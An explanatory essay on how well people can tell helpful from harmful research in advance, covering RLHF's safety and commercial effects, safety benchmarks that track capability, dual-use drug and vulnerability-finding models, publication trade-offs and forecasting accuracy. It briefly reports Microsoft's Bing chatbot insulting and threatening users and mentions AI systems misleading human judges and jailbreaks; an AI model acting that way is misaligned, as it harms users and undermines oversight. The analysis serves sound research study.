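Because people mostly remember dramatic cases, warnings can seem justified far more often than they are. Suppose scientists warn about 100 projects and ten of the warnings are justified. If historians write about eight of those ten but only five of the 90 false alarms, eight of the 13 warnings their readers learn about (62%) will have been justified, compared with 10% of all the warnings. The bias could also run the other way if writers preferred stories about foolish panics.

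Cases of restraint also leave out harms that nobody debated in time. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and more than forty years passed before anyone realized they could destroy the ozone layer. No scientist foresaw the danger and urged restraint, as Szilard did with nuclear fission, so chlorofluorocarbons never appear in lists of restraint that worked or failed.

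Many accounts also come from people with a reputation to protect. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, blamed Bothe's measurement for the decision against graphite, and writers repeated this for decades before Park and colleagues checked the numbers. Even honest memories vary. The BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* points out that Szilard gave two accounts of how he thought of the chain reaction, which place it several weeks apart.

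The deepest problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened if the researchers had chosen differently. The epidemic feared in 1974 never came, but that alone doesn't show whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. Historians can narrow the possibilities only when they find an independent obstacle, such as Germany's lack of clean coke, or when somebody later tests the feared event, as the NIH did with mice. Even a disaster may not settle the matter, since scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory.

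## Telling helpful from harmful directions within AI research

Physicists and biologists mostly argued about whether to hold back a whole kind of research. Many people who worry about AI hope to be more selective, speeding up research that makes AI safer and slowing down research that makes it more dangerous. To do that, they have to tell the two apart in advance, and some lines of AI research are now old enough that we can see how hard this is.

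### Learning from human feedback

People find it hard to write down exactly what they want a machine to do. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed that the machine learn it from people's choices instead. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to score clips so that the scores predict these choices. If it gives the two clips scores of *a* and *b*, it expects the person to pick the first with probability

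1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The system then practises behaviour that scores highly. It learned Atari games and simulated robot movements this way, although people judged less than 1% of what it did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it a complex new behaviour.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wanted the method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety reasons. He expected it to fail in important ways once AI systems could mislead the people judging them, and he thought few researchers would work on those failures until someone had built a simple version. RLHF became a main ingredient of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

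Two months later Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, answered people who thought the work had done more harm than good. He argued that more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical parts as RLHF, and that researchers learn more about failures from a working system than from arguments. He doubted that RLHF had mattered much commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made the later catch-up more abrupt. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

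Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT went viral mainly because it was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Once they agreed to count all AI spending, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be about right. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had made advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

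Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to insult and threaten its users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not a viable product, but he relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Bing.

The two men's estimates ended up much closer than those of the scientists who disagreed about the risk of laboratory accidents. But they were estimating only how much ChatGPT sped up AI. Neither quantified RLHF's effect on safety, so they could have agreed exactly on the acceleration and still disagreed about whether the research was worth doing. Christiano thought the best argument that RLHF had little benefit was about timing. Debate and similar methods turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime.

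A reviewer in 2017 could have foreseen that progress on RLHF would probably help AI businesses as well as safety research, because an AI system that does what people want is easier to sell. The reviewer could not have known how large either effect would be, and calling the project "safety research" would not have helped them estimate it.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

If the label is unreliable, measurement might still distinguish helpful research from harmful research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are simply the more capable models. In the paper, "safetywashing" means presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

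They gave each model a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score is a weighted combination of the results, with weights chosen to make the models' scores differ as much as possible, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that test.

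| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
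| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. The MT-Bench result suggests that training a model to please people is hard to separate from making it more capable, which is relevant to the RLHF dispute.

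Small changes in a test can reverse the result. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One measure of calibration, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 96%, because it also includes a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A company could therefore make its models look safer by training bigger ones and reporting their Brier scores, even if calibration had not improved.

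A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models are more truthful, that is a gain, but it will probably come without special effort, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. The correlation does not show whether research on a property speeds up AI in general. The figures are also rough. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0% to 70%.

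Ren and colleagues also say it is difficult to predict which benchmarks will track capability. For several areas, they list plausible arguments on both sides and then report the measured correlations. This is good evidence that a clever argument is not enough to predict the result, but they did not test how well experts could forecast the correlations. They left out the arguments about weapons knowledge because they considered the negative correlation obvious, so at least one result was easy to predict.

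In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. On one part of a widely used bias test, the rankings resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. Scores on that part are often the only bias results companies report when they release a model.

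Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, which measures how well a model can tell whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, outscoring five of the 21 models they tested, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. They also warn about small samples. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models there was almost no correlation (0.02).

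*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a rate of passes and failures, regardless of how bad a failure would be. A model that is rude once in a hundred answers could get the same score as one that helps a poisoner once in a hundred. A literature review in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that as models grow, some safety properties improve, others get worse, and many stay flat or give mixed results. Measurement can therefore correct some mistaken labels, but only for properties that somebody has learned to test, and usually only once the models exist.

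### One line of research, two kinds of result

Some research is hard to classify as helpful or harmful because the same knowledge serves both purposes. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that a model they used to look for new medicines could also be used to design poisons. The review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that in under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so these predictions are unconfirmed. The researchers withheld operational details and published the result as a warning.

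The researchers had worked for decades on computer methods for finding drugs, but they wrote that the possibility of misuse had never struck them before. They tried the experiment while preparing a talk for a conference on the misuse of new technology, to which a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons had invited them. The harm was foreseeable, because people whose job was to look for such dangers were already asking about them. A reviewer could have spotted the danger, but rejecting the research would not have solved the problem, because drug companies need to predict toxicity to keep harmful compounds out of medicines.

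Nobody could have sorted the results of Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography into helpful and harmful until they existed. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about regular grids of points, and cryptographers expect it to resist future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models produced four papers on it, which Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that one paper describes an attack, which makes one system look weaker, while the other three strengthen the case for a different system, a slower kind of lattice encryption.

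The attack is also much less harmful than it sounds. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, a quantum computer running the attack would need far less time than anyone had expected as the repeating blocks inside the encryption get larger. But the two American standards that use this encryption fix the block size and gain strength by adding more blocks. Breaking even their weakest versions would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. The panel expects the attack to improve, and nobody knows whether an improved version will threaten systems in use.

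The panel welcomed the research and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, at the highest security level they can support. An attack discovered before anyone can carry it out mostly helps defenders, because they have time to replace what is weak. Anthropic had given drafts to cryptographers and the American government two weeks before publication. Earlier in 2026 it had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, it told HAWK's designers before it told the public.

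### When publishing helps defenders

Whether such research does harm depends partly on who can use the results first. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines this. The paper followed OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2, which led critics to borrow arguments for openness from computer security.

For attackers, the questions are whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The type of material released also matters, because working code mostly helps people with little skill, while a new insight mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. For defenders, the questions are whether the warning is new to them, how many people will work on a solution, whether a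 solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

In a simple model, let *q* be the share of the possible harm that attackers would do if nobody published the weakness, since some would find it themselves. Let *u* be the share they would do after publication, since some people would still be unprotected. Publishing reduces harm when *u* < *q*.

| Illustrative case | *q* | *u* | Effect of publishing |
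|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, fast repair | 50% | 10% | Less harm |
| Software flaw, slow repair | 50% | 70% | More harm |
| Recipe for a new virus | 5% | 80% | More harm |

Software often resembles the first row. Programmers can usually fix a flaw completely within weeks, and computers can install the fix automatically. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so secrecy gives little protection. In biology, discoveries are harder to make independently, and defences can take years or never arrive, as with HIV, which still has no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think a recipe for a dangerous virus would often help attackers more than defenders, though less so if doctors could develop a treatment quickly.

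They expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, because AI can exploit social habits. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. As with fake video, the weakness is in people, so no vendor can patch it. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would require surveillance.

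Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten companies could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other nine.

### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

AI that searches for flaws in software should be a favourable case for defenders, since repairs are easiest in software. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, language models went from finding under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85%, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In six months the company had collected more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software, but its staff had managed to check only about 6,000.

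Repairs went even more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by a security company, examined Anthropic's public record in early November. The record listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, it had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anybody, so nobody could have fixed them. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 4,866 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers had no recorded fix. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the record covers only open-source software.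 Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also search their own products with Anthropic's model, and outsiders cannot count the flaws they fix.

Still, the first row of the table is based on fast repair, and many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers with little time. Some reports also waste that time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe real vulnerabilities. If repairs stay slow, publishing the details of every flaw could help attackers more than defenders.

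The damage so far seems small. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. But keeping other flaws secret protects people only until attackers have models that can find them.

### Putting protection first

The most general proposal for sorting research is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that nobody could permanently block a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people might change the order in which technologies arrive.

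Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for governments and funders. They point out that societies already do something similar when they promote low-emission technologies to limit climate change. Some technologies make a dangerous one safer to use, such as a better shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. Others protect people from its effects, as vaccines do, or offer a less risky substitute, as wind turbines do for coal plants.

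One objection to favoring protective technologies is that someone has to know which ones are protective, and whether anyone can know this in advance is in dispute. Defenders can reply that ranking two directions takes less foresight than predicting the effect of either, just as a doctor can know that one drug is safer than another without knowing how long the patient will live.

The reply is right only under a condition. Suppose an assessor's estimate of each project's total value has a typical error of 10 units, and let *r* be the correlation between the two errors. The typical error in the difference between the projects is then

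10 × √(2 × (1 − *r*)).

If the correlation between the errors, *r*, is 0.9, the error in the comparison is about 4.5, so ranking the projects is much easier than judging either of them. If the errors are unrelated, it is about 14, and the comparison is less certain than either estimate. Ranking is easier only when *r* is above 0.5.

Errors in predicting the effects of two projects are likely to be similar when the projects are close variants. Suppose a company could train the same model with or without a system for monitoring what it does. Nobody knows what the model's total effect will be, but most of that uncertainty applies equally to both plans, so someone comparing them only has to judge the monitoring. When the technologies are very different, each has unknowns that the other doesn't.

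Deciding which technology should come first requires predicting when each will arrive, as well as knowing which protects against which. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that AI far more intelligent than people should come before nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom, because the AI could help people to control the nanotechnology. He favoured developing such AI as soon as possible, with great care. But the nanotechnology is still hypothetical, while AI has advanced very quickly. Anyone who had hurried AI along for this reason would have accepted a nearer danger to avoid a more distant one.

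A ranking of research directions is more reliable when it is based on something people can observe now. The record of software flaws found by AI shows that checking and repair are holding defenders back. Without predicting how AI will change the world, a funder can conclude that tools for writing and testing repairs would currently help defenders more than better tools for finding flaws. That conclusion could be outdated within a year. Users would also still have to install repairs quickly, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was.

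Funders who reward protective research also give everyone a reason to call their work protective. Ren and colleagues describe researchers who present ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants, and companies that do the same to look responsible. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety test should report how closely it tracks general capability. Funders could ask applicants for the same information, as well as who is likely to use the result first and whether the people it endangers could protect themselves in time.

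## Tests of how well people predict research and its effects

Grant reviewers predict which research will matter when they choose between applications, and researchers have checked some of those predictions against what happened. Researchers have also scored forecasts of AI progress and guesses about which experiments will work. Forecasts of harm matter most for deciding whether to restrain research, but very few people have scored them.

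### Grant reviewers and later citations

At the NIH, panels of scientists rank the applications in their field. Each rank becomes a percentile score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The NIH then funds applications mostly in order of score until the money runs out.

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with the later results of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores about ten points worse led on average to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The scores still predicted results when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, past grants, experience and institutions, which suggests that reviewers were not simply favouring well-known scientists, whose papers attract citations anyway. Reviewers were best at spotting the most influential work. Grants with scores ten points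 worse led to 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

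The two teams disagree partly because Fang and colleagues left out the weakest applications, which are the easiest to tell apart from the best. They also disagree because Li and Agha asked whether better-scored grants do better on average, while Fang and colleagues asked how well a score predicts the outcome of a particular grant. Even among the top-scoring grants, each point worse in score meant 9.6 fewer citations on average, or 96 fewer for ten points. But grants with the same score typically differ from their average by about 600 citations, so a difference of 96 is hard to see when comparing individual grants.

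Fang and colleagues also suspect that part of the link between scores and citations merely reflects timing, because newer grants tend to have better scores and newer papers tend to collect more citations. Timing cannot explain Li and Agha's main result, since they compared grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year.

A weak signal is still useful to a funder choosing thousands of grants, because the errors largely average out, but it is much less useful to a reviewer deciding whether one project is too dangerous. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best 20% of applications and that funders choose among those by lottery, as New Zealand's Health Research Council was already doing for one type of grant. A lottery makes sense if the worst outcome is a wasted grant, but not if a project could cause a pandemic.

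Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they cannot show what the rejected projects would have achieved. They also measure success by citations, so a paper on making a virus spread more easily does well if many scientists cite it, regardless of how people use the result.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

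The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
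| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single unlikely event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, because things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not four independent mistakes, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

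The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across the tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Always expecting faster progress would therefore not correct forecasters' errors, since it would have made their climate forecasts worse.

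Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

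The participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various disasters were by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term warnings to trust, but the scores give little reason to side with either the pessimists or the optimists.

More recent forecasts of AI abilities have been more accurate. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, scored the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025.

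| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

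The forecasters mostly came close on AI abilities but seriously underestimated cybersecurity. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests, so they were partly predicting what companies would publish. The forecasters also underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The right figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even with the right starting figure, they would have predicted at most $19.2 billion.

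These results don't show that people have become better at forecasting AI since 2022. The newer forecasts covered one year instead of about three. Most participants had also heard of the survey through an AI newsletter and its social media account, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People with such views were less likely to underestimate AI, which makes their low revenue forecasts more surprising.

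### Which experiments will work

A reviewer who wants to know whether a project is dangerous often has to judge whether it will succeed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, removed the results, and asked which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. One pair consisted of two methods for getting past a model's safeguards.

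In one study, 25 researchers who study language models predicted which of two research ideas would work better. Most had published on the topic they were judging. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority chose correctly for 22 (48.9%), about as good as guessing. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but nobody could have identified those experts without seeing the answers. A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers got 29 right (64.4%). Impressive mathematics often misled the experts into choosing ideas that didn't work.

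With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test doesn't firmly establish that the model is better than experts. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each judgement, much less than a serious review would take. The model's result on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence, because it got 77% right even though at least one idea in every pair was newer than its training data. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it got 21 right, which guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time. Models without the special training did no better than guessing.

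*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. Mule and colleagues collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. After training, the small model chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without that training. However, the main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so the model may have learned which kinds of method ranked highest at the time, which is easier than predicting which will rank highest next. The researchers also left out most near-ties, which are the hardest pairs to judge.

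Both studies asked for comparisons, which people often assume are easier than absolute judgements. The experts' score suggests that even two ideas with the same goal are hard to rank when neither is obviously better. A model that ranks ideas well would help researchers avoid wasted experiments, but it could also help attackers, for instance by helping them choose the better way past another model's safeguards. Wen and colleagues also hope to use their model to improve systems that generate research ideas, which could speed up AI research as a whole.

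*SciPredict* (2026) tested how well language models and human experts predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Leading models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and the experts about 20%. These scores can't be compared with those above, which came from questions with only two possible answers. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable, but the models' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

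This is encouraging for advance assessment, because reviewers who can tell which results are predictable can be useful even if most results are not. A review board could ask experts to rate how predictable a project's results are before asking them to predict those results, and give their predictions little weight when the rating is low. A low rating would not mean that the project is safe, so the board should then rely more on containment and on checks during the work.

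### Imagining what could go wrong

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and AI agents think of possible harms. It used four products at different stages of development: a chatbot companion, a talking toy that teaches children science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying.

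The agents used a brainstorming method called the Futures Wheel, which involves listing the consequences of a product, then the consequences of those, for three rounds. Six agents worked separately on each product, all running on the same language model but with different attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic. The team repeated the exercise 30 times per product. In addition, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise, some with AI help. A separate group of 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from.

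The agents listed more risks than people working without AI. With duplicates removed, a typical run listed 27 for the toy and 47 for the griefbot, while experts listed 7 to 17 per product and laypeople 14 to 20. The agents' risks were also larger in scale, such as courts overwhelmed by lawsuits about griefbots and conflicting national laws that disrupt trade. The raters considered 93% of the agents' risks systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. They usually considered no more than half of the unaided human risks systemic, and only 12% of those that experts listed for the griefbot.

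People concentrated on harms to individuals, such as losing touch with reality or being pressured into using the death app. They raised no political or economic risks. The raters found the risks people raised less original than those the agents raised, but more likely to happen and more severe.

Seven senior specialists reviewed the agents' lists for the three less developed products and added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused and no adult ever found out. Another thought an app for assisted dying might steer women towards death in places where they have little access to health care. The specialists also rejected some of the agents' ideas as too vague, true of any AI product, or hard to blame on the product. One doubted that griefbots could cause society to fall apart.

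These results measure the range of harms that people and agents imagined, and what experts thought of them, but not accuracy, since nobody checked whether any of the harms occurred. The comparison also favours the agents somewhat, because their instructions asked for systemic consequences and the raters used a similar definition. A group of 170 experts rated the agents' risks, and a different group of 120 rated the human ones.

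To measure accuracy, researchers would need to know how many of the listed harms happened and how many harms happened that weren't listed. Suppose a product eventually causes ten serious harms. A list of 40 risks that includes seven of them misses three and has 33 false alarms, while a list of 12 that includes five misses five and has seven false alarms. Which list is better depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm and how bad it is to miss a real harm. Chatbot companions already have many users, so researchers could start checking the risks listed for them now.

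### Harm forecasts that can be checked

The survey that Epoch AI scored included a few questions about danger. OpenAI used to rate its models' risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical, and forecasters estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. Many forecasters had correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but they hadn't expected models to give much help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

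Even these forecasts were about what models can do, as judged by their developer, and a rating can rise without anyone being harmed.

People warned that fake images, voices and videos would do harm in the 2024 elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But in December, Meta reported that AI-generated content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social topics that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections.

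Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and the figure doesn't show how many people the fakes persuaded. Still, people who expected convincing fakes to dominate the 2024 elections seem to have overestimated the scale, though some people did try to use fakes, as others had predicted. Most of the warnings can't be scored more precisely because they included no probability or definition of serious harm.

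### Why so few harm forecasts are scored

People predict best when a quantity has been changing steadily, the deadline is close and somebody will publish the result. Benchmark scores a year ahead meet these conditions, and developers can predict some results more precisely from training curves. People are worse at predicting sudden breakthroughs, such as the Olympiad gold, how much others will use a technology, and how the public will react to it. Harm usually depends on use and reaction, so people predict it badly too.

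Serious harms are also rare, so evidence about who predicts them well accumulates slowly. Suppose one expert thinks that each experiment of a certain kind has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. A run of 100 experiments without a disaster has a 37% chance of occurring if the first expert is right and a 90% chance if the second is. Such a run would therefore favour the second expert by only about 2.5 to 1, even though the two estimates differ tenfold. Scoring predictions cannot help with risks too grave to take 100 times, such as human extinction.

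Predictions of harm are also hard to test because a warning that people heed can look false when the harm doesn't happen. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) conclude in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that developers should not judge their foresight by whether the predicted harm occurred. They propose asking instead how a team looked for possible harms, whom it consulted and what it did about the harms it found. This is a fair way to judge whether a team was careful, but if nobody checks whether its predictions were accurate, a team could follow every step and keep worrying about the wrong things.

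Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting events that come before the harm. Before a company trains a model, for instance, a panel could estimate the chance that outside testers will get past its safeguards within a month, or that criminals will use it in a confirmed attack within a year of release. The panel could give separate estimates for release with and without a particular safeguard. Evaluators could score only the estimate for the option the company chooses, but scores over many releases would show whether the panel's warnings deserve attention.

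## Predicting what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained

Unlike grant reviewers, AI companies can make forecasts by training small models cheaply, recording how results improve with size, and extending the curve to a larger model they have not yet trained. This works very well for predicting pretraining loss, but much less well for predicting what the finished model can do.

### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

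In pretraining, a language model practises predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text kept out of the training data, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and reverses the sign:

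L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

This is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation to train a model. A scaling law describes the curve, often as

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b).

Here C is the amount of computation, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate E, A and b from small training runs.

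Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation, and their losses are 1.30, 0.90 and 0.70. The first hundredfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.20. If the pattern holds, the next will lower it by 0.10, so a model trained with a million units should have a loss of 0.60. The fitted law is L = 0.50 + 0.80 × C^(−0.15), where L is the loss and C is the computation. The three small runs together use about 1% of the computation that the large run needs. But if random variation had raised the third model's loss by 0.02, to 0.72, the forecast would have risen by about 0.04, to 0.64.

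According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of these forecasts were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

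The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision, given the odds at the time, even if it had turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

A scaling law also assumes that the developer keeps using the same methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the 2025 methods and data needed about 1/44 as much computation as those from 2019 to get the same result. Somebody who fitted a scaling law in 2019 could have predicted the effect of using more computation, but not the effect of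 these improvements.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

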